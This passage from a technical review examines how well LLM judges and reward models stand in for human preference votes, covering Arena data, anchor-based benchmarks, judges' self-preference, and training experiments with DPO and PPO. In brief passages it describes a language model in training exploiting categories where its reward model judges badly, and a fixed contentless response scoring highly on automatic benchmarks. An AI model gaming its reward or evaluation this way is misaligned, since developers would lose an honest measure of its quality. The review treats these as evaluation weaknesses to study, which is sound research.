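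*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides a cleaner test of simple features because it tests predictions on people whose ratings were not used to fit the model, rather than only on new pairs. It uses PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which participants held several conversations with AI models. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 1,396 participants, 21 models and 29,347 responses. A linear model using only some text features, which AI model wrote each response and where the response appeared on the screen correctly ordered 65.8% of response pairs from held-out participants. Replacing the linear model with gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, added 1.1 percentage points.

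Length was the most important text feature. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher, similarity to the prompt with 3.7 points, and lists and headings with 1.9, while refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers were associated with a rating 2.1 points lower. Much of the model's success, however, came from information about who wrote the response. Authorship and screen position alone explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within a conversation, and adding all the text features raised this to 25.6%.

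Later in each conversation, participants chose between two responses from the same AI model, so features could not predict the choice by revealing which model wrote each response. The feature weights from the opening turn identified the preferred response in only 54.8% of these 17,908 pairs, down from 65.8%. Part of the drop may occur because two responses from one model are often so similar that people have little reason to prefer either, which limits how accurate any predictor can be. Developers using best-of-n also choose among responses from one model, so they should expect simple features to perform closer to 54.8%.

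### What training on votes adds

In the advertising study by Ai and colleagues, the small judge tuned on human votes was right on 51% of comparisons with a "sponsored" label and 56% without one. A majority vote of the eight untuned judges was right on 48% and 50%. These figures look low compared with Arena's because the judge had to choose between A, B and a tie. If 50% of people choose A, 25% choose B and 25% call a tie, no proxy can be right more than 50% of the time, and two people chosen at random agree 37.5% of the time.

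Some of the tuned judge's lead came from learning when to call a tie. On unlabeled advertisements, it recognised 53% of the comparisons that people had called ties, while GPT-5.4 recognised 3%. GPT-5.4 hardly ever answered "tie", though a different prompt might change that. The overall scores also average six questions, one of which is only about which advertisement is easier to notice. Training on votes helped, but on the question closest to ordinary preference, which version people preferred overall, the gain was small and depended on whether the advertisements were labeled. The tuned judge led by 59% to 55% for unlabeled advertisements, but GPT-5.4 led by 55% to 54% for labeled ones.

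Another way to use votes is to train a probe on a language model's internal activations. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) did this with Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a small open model that runs its layers four times for each token. The votes came from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human choices between two replies. A linear classifier picked the preferred reply in 61.5% of held-out pairs, and a small neural network did so in 64.9%. Choosing the longer reply was right in only 51.8%, so length matters far less in this dataset than on Arena. Kirin held out pairs rather than annotators, so the same people may have labelled both the training and the test data.

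The first version of the paper reported 95.2%. The ceiling gives a reason to doubt such a number straight away, since any two annotators would have to agree on at least 91% of pairs for a proxy to reach it. Kirin later traced that figure and two others to errors in the tests:

- The 95.2% came from a network that tended to choose whichever reply came first, and the test always put the preferred reply first. When Kirin reran it, the network scored 94.9% in that order and 19.2% with the replies swapped. Adding up its scores from both orders cancels the habit and gives 64.7%. The habit was strongest after the second round of training and had disappeared by the fourth, so by reporting the round with the highest test score, Kirin had picked the most biased version.
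- A linear classifier's 84.5% came from overlap between the training and test data. Each pair supplied two rows, one for A minus B and one for B minus A, and a random split often put one in each set. The classifier had in effect already seen the answers. Keeping both rows in the same set brought the result down to 61.5%.
- The second version of the paper had an error in the other direction. The software cut off the ends of long conversations, which is where the two replies differ. In 649 of 8,000 test pairs the inputs became identical, and the scoring rule counted every one as a mistake. Giving those pairs half credit raised that version's figure from 56.5% to 60.6%.

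After these corrections, the results fall in the same range of 60% to 70% as most of the two-way tests above.

### DSArena: people and judges on long reports

*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent judges on much longer outputs. On its website, a user uploads a dataset and describes a task, such as explaining differences in health spending between countries. Two AI models then each write and run code and produce a full report. The user chooses one model and the site chooses the other, but the site randomises their positions and hides their names until the user has voted. The average analysis takes 12 minutes, and the average PDF report has 13 pages. Over four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 models.

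Three LLM judges then compared 500 of the same pairs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed with the user on 67.2%, MiMo V2.6 Pro on 66.6% and GPT-5.6 Luna on 66.2%. With 500 pairs the margin of error is about 4 points, so the test does not show which judge is best. The scores are close to the PPE results from 2024, but the tasks are too different to conclude that judges have stopped improving. The highest agreement an outsider can reach may also be lower here, because the only voter on each pair was the person who had set the task. That person knew what the analysis was for and how much background the request had left out.

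Sun and colleagues looked for features that users and judges value differently. For each feature, they took the pairs of analyses that differed on it and counted how often the winner had more of it (or, for speed, was faster).

| The chosen analysis had | Users | Average of three judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| More figures | 69.7% | 56.7% | +13.0 |
| More pages | 68.9% | 57.6% | +11.3 |
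| A shorter running time | 37.4% | 31.1% | +6.3 |
| More generated files | 64.9% | 71.7% | −6.8 |
| More tool calls | 60.6% | 67.9% | −7.3 |

Users and judges differed little on the number of words or tables. The judges gave more credit for visible work behind the report, such as tool calls (single actions by the agent, like running a script), while users gave more credit for what they could see in the report itself. In their written explanations, the judges stressed validation, consistent numbers and statistical support. The reasons users gave most often were that the winner was more complete (61%), was more accurate (48%) and had better charts (32%).

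As a baseline, choosing the report with more figures would have matched the user on 69.7% of the table's pairs where the number of figures differed, slightly more often than any judge did across all 500 pairs. That rule may not work as well elsewhere. Across all 2,038 votes, the report with more figures won only 57.2% of the time and the one with more pages only 50.4%. These rates differ from the table's by far too much for the 500 pairs to be a simple random sample, so those pairs must be unusual in some way. The gaps between users and judges on figures and pages may be smaller in the full data.

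Sun and colleagues also examined 37 pairs in which one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in 15 pairs (40.5%), GPT-5.6 Luna and MiMo V2.6 Pro each chose it in 29 (78.4%), and Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose it in 25 (67.6%). In one example, a user who had asked for a survival analysis, which estimates the time until an event, preferred the report with stronger charts. All three models preferred the other report, and two of them explained that it dealt properly with cases whose outcome was still unknown and did not treat the lack of a significant difference as proof that two groups were the same. Both are standard statistical points that a user in a hurry could easily miss.

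However, the judges themselves defined those 37 pairs by agreeing that one report was more correct and the other had better figures. No independent statistician checked the pairs. A judge that has called a report more correct is likely to choose it, so the high percentages for the judges are partly a result of how the pairs were selected. If the judges were wrong about correctness in some cases, the users may have been right. The sample is also small. With 15 out of 37, the margin of error is about 16 points, so users may have been evenly divided. The result is a reason to suspect that people reward good charts over sound statistics, but confirming it would require experts to rate correctness without seeing the judges' verdicts.

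### Whose preference a proxy predicts

The 75% ceiling applies to a proxy that doesn't know who is voting. Whether it could do better with that knowledge depends on why people disagree. At one extreme, three quarters of people always prefer detailed answers and one quarter always prefer short ones. A proxy that knew each person's taste could then reach 100%, while one fitted to everyone's votes would still average 75% because it would be wrong about every vote from the minority. At the other extreme, everyone has the same taste but is inconsistent, choosing the detailed answer three times out of four, so knowing who is voting wouldn't help. One vote per person can't distinguish these cases, but asking the same people twice would. In the first case they would always repeat their choice, and in the second they would repeat it only 62.5% of the time.

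Chen and colleagues let the weight of each text feature vary between people and between one person's conversations, and found signs of both kinds of variation. People differed consistently on five of twelve features, most of all on length. On the scale they used, the average weight of length was 0.23, with a standard deviation between people of 0.17. If the weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of people prefer shorter responses, other things being equal. For most features, though, weights varied at least as much between one person's conversations as between people.

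These differences were too hard to measure to help much with prediction. Chen and colleagues tried adding a dozen kinds of personal information to their 65.8% baseline, and the largest gain was 0.13 points. Demographic details and experience with AI made the predictions 0.55 points worse. This is probably because there was too little data, as the typical participant had only six conversations. When the researchers estimated each person's weights separately from two halves of their history, the two sets had a correlation of just 0.02. Correlations were almost as low in simulations where people really did differ by the estimated amount. The experiment therefore shows that six conversations are too few to learn a person's taste this way, but not whether a longer history would be enough. Chen and colleagues also cite a follow-up that brought back 530 of the participants two years later and found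 only marginal gains from tuning a model on one person's preferences.

Asking people in general terms what they wanted helped little. Before their conversations, participants used sliders to rate how important it was for an AI to be factual, creative, safe and so on. Adding these ratings to the text features lowered accuracy by 0.23 points, a change small enough to be chance. Specific complaints were more informative. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight in other conversations. None of the sliders covered length, although it affected ratings more than any other feature in the study. A developer who wants to personalise a proxy would probably learn more by asking users whether they want shorter answers than by asking about their broad values.

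*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well proxies predict individual preferences. It uses questions from real users, each with a list of what the user wanted the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that followed the list and another that deliberately avoided it. Human annotators rated from 1 to 5 how well each response met the user's wishes. Responses that followed the list averaged about 4.9, and the others averaged about 1.5. Gemini 3 Flash itself got the best score on the test, picking the intended response 75.9% of the time in one of three subject areas and 72.4% and 75.5% in the others.

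Most of the models received only the question and the responses, with no information about the user. If the responses differed only in how well they suited that user, these models should have scored about 50%. Their higher scores suggest that the intended response was often better for almost anyone. Ma and colleagues accept that personal wishes overlap with general ones, and their annotators also rated the intended responses as more helpful (about 4.9, compared with about 4.4 for the others). Five methods designed or adapted for personal preferences did no better, scoring between 49% and 68%. The users never voted on these pairs and might not have preferred the intended responses, so the benchmark measures only whether a model can recognise a response written to a user's list.

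## Whether proxies rank models as people do

A proxy that disagrees with voters on a third of response pairs can still put models in the right order, because a ranking averages over many pairs. The ranking's accuracy depends less on how many errors the proxy makes than on whether those errors favour particular models.

### How errors cancel out

When a proxy's errors do not depend on which model people chose, its pairwise agreement determines how much of the better model's lead it will show. If people choose model X over model Y with probability p and the proxy's pairwise agreement is a, then

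proxy's win rate for X − 0.5 = (2a − 1)(p − 0.5)

As long as a, the chance that the proxy agrees with people on a given prompt, is above 0.5, the proxy puts the same model first as people do. But if people prefer model X to another model on 60% of prompts and a is 2/3, X's lead over an even split shrinks from 10 points to 3.3. The number of comparisons needed to detect a lead grows with the inverse square of the lead, so the proxy needs nine times as many. It takes about 96 human votes, or about 860 proxy verdicts, for the usual 95% margin of error to exclude an even match. Using the proxy is often still worthwhile, since a verdict costs far less than a vote.

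The order reverses if the proxy's errors favour Y by more than those 3.3 points. This may happen when the proxy scores long answers too highly and Y writes long answers. Testing more prompts would only make the developer more confident in the wrong order.

Real errors also depend on how close the two answers are. According to Brocai and Becker's *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), close pairs produce much of a judge's inconsistency and much of its disagreement with people, but these pairs often matter least for recovering a human ranking. A judge that guesses on near-ties may therefore rank models better than one with fewer errors that all favour the same model.

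### AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and the anchor

Comparing every pair among 22 models on 750 prompts takes 173,250 judgments, and the number grows roughly with the square of the number of models. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two widely used automatic benchmarks, need far fewer judgments because they compare every model with a single anchor model. An LLM judge compares each of a model's answers with the anchor's answer to the same prompt, and the verdicts determine the model's win rate or Bradley–Terry score. Adding a model then takes one judgment per prompt, however many models are already on the list. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions taken from earlier datasets. Version 2.0 of Arena-Hard has 500 difficult queries from real users, such as software and mathematics problems, and 250 creative-writing requests.

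A length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, published in 2024, corrects for judges' preference for longer answers. Automatic benchmarks had other weaknesses too, since a fixed response with no relevant content once scored highly on them.

Early studies found that LLM judges' results correlated highly with human evaluation, which helped make such benchmarks standard. A larger, more recent test found a weaker match. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) had five judge models compare all pairs of 22 models on the Arena-Hard prompts, for a total of 866,250 judgments. From these, they worked out how each judge would have ranked the models with each of the 22 as the anchor. They compared these rankings with the judge's own ranking from all pairs and with the human ratings on Arena's September 2025 leaderboard.

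Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It is the share of model pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, tau with the human ranking averaged 0.48 over the 22 anchors. The judge and the voters therefore agreed on the order of about 74% of model pairs on average, compared with the 50% expected from a random ranking. The averages for the other four judges ranged from 0.34 to 0.51.

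The choice of anchor made a large difference. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, tau was 0.58 when the anchor was Qwen3 32B but 0.32 when it was o3, the strongest model in the set. With GPT-OSS 20B as the judge, tau ranged from about 0.50 to 0.20 and was again lowest with o3. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared the results with the all-pairs ranking, the weakest models also made poor anchors, and models of middling strength did best.

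A very strong anchor wastes judgments, because a prompt on which every model loses to it provides no evidence about which of them is better. This happened on about 500 of the 750 prompts when o3 was the anchor. A very weak anchor also wastes judgments, because every model tends to beat it. If a share q of the models beats the anchor on a prompt and there are no ties, two models chosen at random get different verdicts with probability 2q(1 − q). That is 50% when half the models beat the anchor, but 18% when a tenth of them do. The judges in this study also marked ties and distinguished clear wins from slight ones, which helps to separate models. Even so, two models got different verdicts on only 61% of prompts with the most informative anchor, o3 Mini, and on 45% with o3.

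Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated how many prompts a benchmark needs to separate two models, given this waste. The table's figures are for a one-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. A prompt is informative if the two models get different verdicts on it.

| Share of informative prompts won by the better model | Informative prompts needed | Total with o3 Mini as anchor | Total with o3 as anchor |
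|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70% | 37 | 61 | 83 |

Arena-Hard's 750 prompts are enough to detect a 60% share of wins but not a 55% share, even with the best anchor, and two versions of one model may well be as close as 55%. With an average anchor, detecting a 55% share takes 1,143 prompts, or about 930 if the test also uses the size of each win, which is still more than the benchmark has.

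Most of the disagreement with people remains even without an anchor. When DeepSeek-V3 compared all pairs of models directly, its tau with the human ranking was 0.495, barely above the 0.48 average for single anchors. A good anchor brings a benchmark closer to the judge's own ranking, but here that ranking differed noticeably from the voters'. The prompts may account for part of the difference, since the human ratings cover everything Arena's visitors ask, while Arena-Hard concentrates on difficult queries and creative writing.

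For a full leaderboard, Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend a mid-ranked anchor and a small trial to check that it separates the models. Ten prompts were enough to identify the least informative anchors. With only three models, testing every pair takes no more comparisons than testing each model against an outside anchor. A developer who only wants to know whether a new version beats the old one should compare the two directly.

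### Five judges on the same votes

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, removed both the anchor and the difference in prompts. They gave five judges 4,000 pairs of answers from nine models, which Arena visitors had voted on between April and July 2025. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie. Before collecting the verdicts, they registered a prediction that the judges' median tau with the human ranking would exceed 0.8, but it was 0.67.

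In the table, kappa measures how far agreement with individual votes exceeds chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In 23 pairs of models, people preferred one model at least 60% of the time. The last column shows in how many of these pairs samples of up to 100 of the judge's verdicts did not reliably favour the model people preferred.

| Judge | Kappa | Kendall's tau | Model pairs in the wrong order (of 36) | Clear human results not reproduced (of 23) |
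|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 | 16 |
| Majority of the five | 0.27 | 0.78 | 4 | 3 |

Flash-Lite and Haiku 4.5 agreed only modestly with single votes but ranked the models nearly correctly, which illustrates the averaging argument. They also did better than the calculation with random errors suggests. Each matched the human result on 22 of the 23 model pairs with samples of 25 verdicts, while human votes needed samples of 50 or more on eight of them. This is probably because a good judge usually sides with the majority, so it gives the more popular model a larger lead than individual voters do.

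More verdicts did little to improve the other three judges' rankings, because their win rates on many model pairs were either on the wrong side of 50% or too close to it. Choosing a different judge would have improved the ranking more than doubling the number of prompts would have.

The more capable Claude models matched voters less well than the cheap one. Han and Kim suggest that the more capable models may weigh correctness more heavily than casual voters do, but they can't test this with their data. Luna may have done poorly because it ran with its reasoning switched off, while Opus and Sonnet reasoned briefly. The study used one prompt for all the judges, so these figures describe particular set-ups rather than fixed abilities of the models.

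A developer without human votes might check one judge's ranking against that of a judge from another company. Haiku 4.5 and Flash-Lite each reached the human conclusion on 22 of 23 model pairs, but they were wrong about the same pair, so comparing them would not have revealed the mistake. When Luna was required to agree with either of them, only eight pairs had a conclusion, and seven of those conclusions were correct. A second judge can expose a bad one but leave many comparisons undecided, and two judges that agree may share a bias. In a September 2026 analysis by Arena, which Han and Kim summarise, human voters agreed with unanimous verdicts from twelve judges only 60.6% of the time, though some of the voters who disagreed were probably in a minority.

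### Why studies report such different correlations

On the PPE benchmark, the best judges' rankings of models correlated with the human ranking at up to 0.97, while the three judges Sun and colleagues tested on data-analysis reports scored 0.46 to 0.64. These figures are hard to compare, partly because researchers use two measures, Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau. Rho is the ordinary correlation between models' positions in two rankings, and it is usually higher than tau. In Han and Kim's results, one pair of rankings has a tau of 0.89 and a rho of 0.97, and another has a tau of 0.67 and a rho of 0.78.

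How much the models differ in quality matters more. A proxy that agrees with people two-thirds of the time, and whose errors are random, needs about 130 verdicts to separate two models 200 rating points apart, but about 167,000 if they are 5 points apart. A study that includes some very weak models contains many pairs that almost any proxy will order correctly. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) used an early set of Arena models that ranged from GPT-4 down to Dolly and LLaMA-13B. The combined ranking from ten judges had a rho of 0.97, which rose to 0.996 when the method gave less weight to unreliable judges. These figures are weak evidence of how well the same judges would order five leading models from 2026.

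Correlations over few models are also unstable. Reversing the order of one pair changes tau by 0.06 with nine models, but by 0.01 with 20. For each of their five judges, Han and Kim simulated a judge with the same rates of agreement and ties but with randomly placed errors. All five real taus fell within the simulated range. With nine models, you can't tell from tau alone whether a judge's errors are random or favour particular models.

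The human ranking contains sampling error too. Sun and colleagues compared rankings based on 500 votes over 12 models, or about 83 appearances per model. Even a proxy that measured users' average preferences exactly would not match such a ranking perfectly. Part of the shortfall from 1 is therefore noise in the votes, but systematic differences between users and judges, such as how much interest they have in charts, probably contribute too.

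Style control can change which human ranking a proxy has to match. In RSI Arena, where people compare models that AI systems have trained, Huang and colleagues found that a model called NVIDIA Instruct led the Astra-trained model by 1,134 points to 1,041. After they adjusted for style, the two nearly tied at 1,054 and 1,061, and the Astra-trained model came first in only 58% of resamples of the data. A judge that scores long answers higher would match the unadjusted ranking better than the adjusted one, and the reverse would be true of a judge that ignores length. Arena's default leaderboard is style-controlled, which may have lowered the correlations in the anchor study if that study's judges scored answers higher for length or formatting.

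### Judges that favour their own family

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers, or those of related models, too highly. It matters most when a company uses its own model to compare its products with a rival's. Han and Kim looked for it by subtracting the voters' average score for each company's models from the judge's average score. Opus 5.5 scored Anthropic's models 10 points higher than voters did, and Flash-Lite scored Google's 16 points higher. Voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine models, while the Opus and Sonnet judges ranked it fourth.

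This does not prove that the judges favour models from their own companies. Haiku 4.5, also made by Anthropic, scored Anthropic's models 10 points lower than voters did and Google's 13 points higher, nearly as large a boost as Google's own Flash-Lite gave them. The top four models in the human ranking came from Google and OpenAI, and the bottom three from Anthropic. A judge that usually picks the answer most people prefer will exaggerate the popular models' leads, so it will seem to favour the companies that make them. That could explain much of Flash-Lite's apparent preference for Google's models, but not Opus 5.5's for Anthropic's, which voters ranked last. However, Luna, an OpenAI model, scored Anthropic's models 25 points higher than voters did, so Opus may just favour a style of answer that other judges also favour.

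Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found the same confusion in a common measure of family preference, which had a correlation of 0.95 with the strength of the models being judged. Their alternative measure compares how different judges rate the same answers. If Llama judges choose Llama answers more often than Qwen, Gemma and Yi judges do, the quality of those answers can't be the reason. By this measure, judges from all four families favoured their own family's answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The effect shrank by 61% after controlling for the probability each judge assigned to the text, so judges may be responding to familiar wording. A bias of this size could reverse a 60–40 human preference if the judge was otherwise right on two thirds of pairs.

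Uncertainty can also look like self-preference. A model that failed to solve a mathematics problem may not recognise the right solution, and may pick its own wrong answer by guessing. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, checked for this by reproducing four earlier studies with 16 models and nine datasets. On questions where the judge's answer was worse than a reference answer, they measured the probability that the judge would choose its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the reference, and measured the probability that the judge would choose that one. They counted only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference.

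On the multiple-choice test MMLU, for example, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answers with a probability of 35.5%, but only 0.3 points of this remained after the subtraction. For Qwen2.5-72B, the probability was 62%, and 19 points remained. Across all the experiments, uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. The results of half the experiments were no longer statistically significant.

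The remainder varied by model. Within the Qwen2.5 family, it rose on MMLU from 3 points for the model with 3 billion parameters to 19 for the one with 72 billion, so it can be large for a particular judge even when the average is small. On open-ended tasks, Roytburg and colleagues used other language models to decide which answer was worse, and those labels may also be biased. The models they tested are older than the judges developers now use. Arena's analysis covered newer judges and found that most of the twelve favoured their own answers and those of sibling models more than the voters did.

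Excluding a company's own models from the judging may not prevent the problem. *Preference Leakage* (Li et al., 2026) found that judges also favour related "student" models, which learn from text that another model generated. A developer who trains a model on one system's answers and then uses that system as the judge should expect it to overrate the model.

### Related models and the Bradley–Terry score

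The human ratings also have a systematic error in comparisons between related models. The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that the gap between two models' scores determines the odds that one beats the other. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on 1.8 million Arena votes in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 direct votes against Llama 3 8B, excluding ties, while the two models' results against shared opponents implied 60.3%.

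A likely explanation is that near-copies share most of their habits. A voter who dislikes bulleted lists will mark down both versions of a model that uses them, so the choice depends on the few details that differ, and the better version wins more consistently. When the models are unrelated, such tastes affect the choice and bring the votes closer to an even split.

Bakshi and colleagues added a multiplier k to the formula:

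log-odds that A beats B = k(s_A − s_B)

Here s is a model's score, and k is 1 for unrelated models. The best-fitting k was 1.37 for two versions of one model, 1.26 for two sizes from the same generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same company. With k = 1.37, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and 70% becomes 76%. In a simple statistical model where each vote depends on the two scores plus random noise, k = 1/√(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the noise in the two models' appeal. If the noise is uncorrelated for unrelated models, a k of 1.37 corresponds to a ρ of 0.47.

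The size of the effect depends on how the analysis treats ties, which are more common between versions of one model (44% of votes) than between unrelated models (35%). Counting a tie as half a win for each side, as Arena does, lowers the multiplier for versions from 1.37 to 1.19. A smaller set of votes from 2025 gave a multiplier of 1.24 for versions, with a wide margin of error. The direction of the effect is well supported, but 1.37 is not reliable enough to use as a standard correction. When Bakshi and colleagues applied their multipliers unchanged to newer models, they could not show that the predicted odds improved.

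The error hardly affects the leaderboard's order. About 89% of the votes are between unrelated models, and correcting the error moved no model by more than 8 rating points. The error matters when a company compares a new version of a model with the old one, because the ratings will tend to understate the better version's lead. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes gave the win rate between two related models to within 3 points, while votes against other opponents left an error of 2.5 points however many there were. A proxy that correctly predicts the direct vote between two versions will also seem to exaggerate the difference if a developer checks it against their ratings, so a fair test uses direct votes.

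## Whether better-scoring reward models train better-liked models

A proxy that ranks finished models well may still be a poor guide for training a new one. The direct test of a reward model is to train a language model with it and ask people whether they like the result. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this test as expensive and noisy, because the outcome also depends on the training algorithm, its settings and the amount of computation. Developers would rather compare reward models by a score that takes only hours to compute. Such a score helps only if higher-scoring reward models also train models that people like better, and few experiments have checked this with human votes.

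### Nine reward models and one language model

Frick and colleagues ran such a check for the PPE benchmark. They picked nine general-purpose reward models that were popular, recent and successful on RewardBench, an older benchmark. With each one they trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and kept everything else the same:

1. They collected 8,000 prompts: 7,000 from Arena conversations, 500 from the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro and 500 from a set of competition mathematics problems.
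2. The original Llama model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, at varying temperatures so that the responses would differ.
3. Each reward model scored all 128,000 responses. Its favourite response to a prompt became the preferred one, and the rejected one came from a randomly drawn position in its ranking. The drawn positions were the same for all nine reward models.
4. DPO trained one copy of Llama on each reward model's 8,000 pairs.
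5. The nine trained models went onto Arena from 10 to 16 September 2024, together with three unaltered models. Visitors compared these twelve only with one another and cast 12,190 blind votes, about 2,000 per model.

| Model | Rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, unaltered | 1228 | 1218–1238 |
| Trained with Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 1206–1226 |
| Trained with Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 1199–1219 |
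| Trained with InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 1194–1212 |
| Trained with Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 1191–1209 |
| Trained with ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | 1181–1198 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, unaltered** | **1178** | **1168–1187** |
| Trained with Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 1166–1185 |
| Trained with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| Trained with InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
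| Trained with Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 1163–1180 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, unaltered | 1152 | 1143–1162 |

Four of the nine trained models scored 2 to 6 points below the model they started from. Those gaps are well within the margin of error, so training probably did little to change how much voters liked these models. Training with the best reward model added 38 points, enough for the trained model to win about 55% of votes against the original and close three quarters of the original's gap to a model almost nine times its size. A reward model's size did not predict how well the model it trained would score. Nemotron, with 340 billion parameters, came last, and the model trained with InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter reward model scored 31 points higher than the one trained with the 20-billion-parameter version.

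### Which scores predicted the votes

Frick and colleagues then compared these ratings with the nine reward models' benchmark scores. Pairwise agreement with the PPE benchmark's human votes best predicted the ratings, with a correlation of about 0.77. How well a reward model reproduced the human ranking of 20 existing models had almost no correlation with the ratings, perhaps because every response in training came from the same model.

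The PPE benchmark also tests whether a reward model can tell a single model's correct responses from its incorrect ones, which looks closer to what a reward model does in training. These correctness scores predicted the trained models' ratings less well than agreement with voters did. Among the subjects tested, mathematics predicted them best. Voters don't always choose the correct answer, so a reward model that does may train a model they like less. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the final ratings for style, their correlations with the human-vote scores fell slightly, and those with the correctness scores stayed the same.

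Reward models did better in training if they had no weak category of prompt. Frick and colleagues put the scores for six categories, such as coding and hard prompts, on a common scale, then judged each reward model by its weaker categories instead of its average. This raised the correlation for pairwise agreement to 0.80. Their explanation is that a language model in training can exploit any kind of prompt on which the reward model judges badly.

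Scores on RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings. RewardBench, from 2024, has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response, in four groups: chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Some pairs compare working code with buggy code, or a proper refusal with a harmful answer. All nine reward models were chosen because they scored well on RewardBench, and the remaining differences between them may mostly reflect how closely each developer had tuned to the benchmark. The negative correlation therefore doesn't show that a high RewardBench score is generally a bad sign.

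### How much nine reward models can show

With nine data points, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, so pairwise agreement may be an excellent predictor or a weak one. The sample is too small to distinguish a correlation of 0.77 from one of 0.80.

The figure is also the highest of at least 74 correlations, since Frick and colleagues compared seven measures in seven categories of prompt and five measures on five correctness tests. If all 74 were independent and none reflected a real relationship, the chance that at least one reached 0.77 would still be about 40%. The actual chance is lower because the measures overlap heavily and pairwise agreement was an obvious candidate from the start. Still, the highest correlation in such a comparison tends to overstate the real relationship.

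The experiment also resembled the benchmark more closely than a developer's own project might. The 7,000 Arena prompts came from the same pool of 50,000 votes as the benchmark's pairs, and visitors to the same website judged the trained models. If those visitors are biased toward long answers, a reward model with the same bias will do well both on the benchmark and in the final vote. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations* warns of this problem, which arises because human approval serves as both the training signal and the test.

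Some of the benchmark's creators had also helped build the two Athene reward models, which took the top two places. Voting was blind, so voters could not favour the team's models, but two successful models from one team can largely produce a correlation calculated from only nine. Calculated from the published tables, the correlation between the average correctness score and the ratings is about 0.6 for all nine reward models and about 0.3 without the Athene pair.

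### RewardBench 2 and training with PPO

Malik and colleagues ran 17 training experiments with PPO for RewardBench 2, their successor to RewardBench. The new benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and following instructions exactly. All the runs started from one model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine automatic tests. A version that its developers had trained further with DPO on similar preference data averaged 60.3.

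Reward models with low RewardBench 2 scores trained worse language models, but the benefit of a higher score soon levelled off. Reward models that suited the language model and scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 brought it to about the same level as DPO had. The benchmark would therefore have been little help to a developer choosing between two decent reward models.

Part of this levelling-off may come from how Malik and colleagues report their results. For each reward model, they give the best checkpoint across several settings, so a reward model that briefly improved the trained model and then made it worse could look as good as one that improved it throughout.

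Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the language model were built from different starting models, or when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. For example, a reward model built from Llama 3.1 Instruct did badly at training the Tulu model, although both descend from the same Llama base model. Some of the top scorers on RewardBench 2 often failed to improve the language model at all. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a successful reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

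Whether the reward model and the model it trains come from the same family does not explain the results of Frick and colleagues. Their third-best reward model, InternLM2-7B, is not from the Llama family, while Skywork's reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B brought no improvement. The training method may explain the difference, since only PPO keeps producing new responses that an unsuitable reward model may score wrongly.

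RewardBench 2 was a much better guide to best-of-n results. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven benchmarks, and each model's average result had a correlation of 0.87 with its RewardBench 2 score. The models ranged from weak to strong, which makes a high correlation easier to reach than among nine good models.

None of these experiments used human votes to measure the outcome. The nine tests after PPO were automatic benchmarks, and a reward model that made answers clearer or more pleasant to read might have barely changed the benchmark scores. The plateau therefore shows that training with decent reward models produced similar skills, but not whether people would have liked the resulting models equally.

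### Reward models standing in for people

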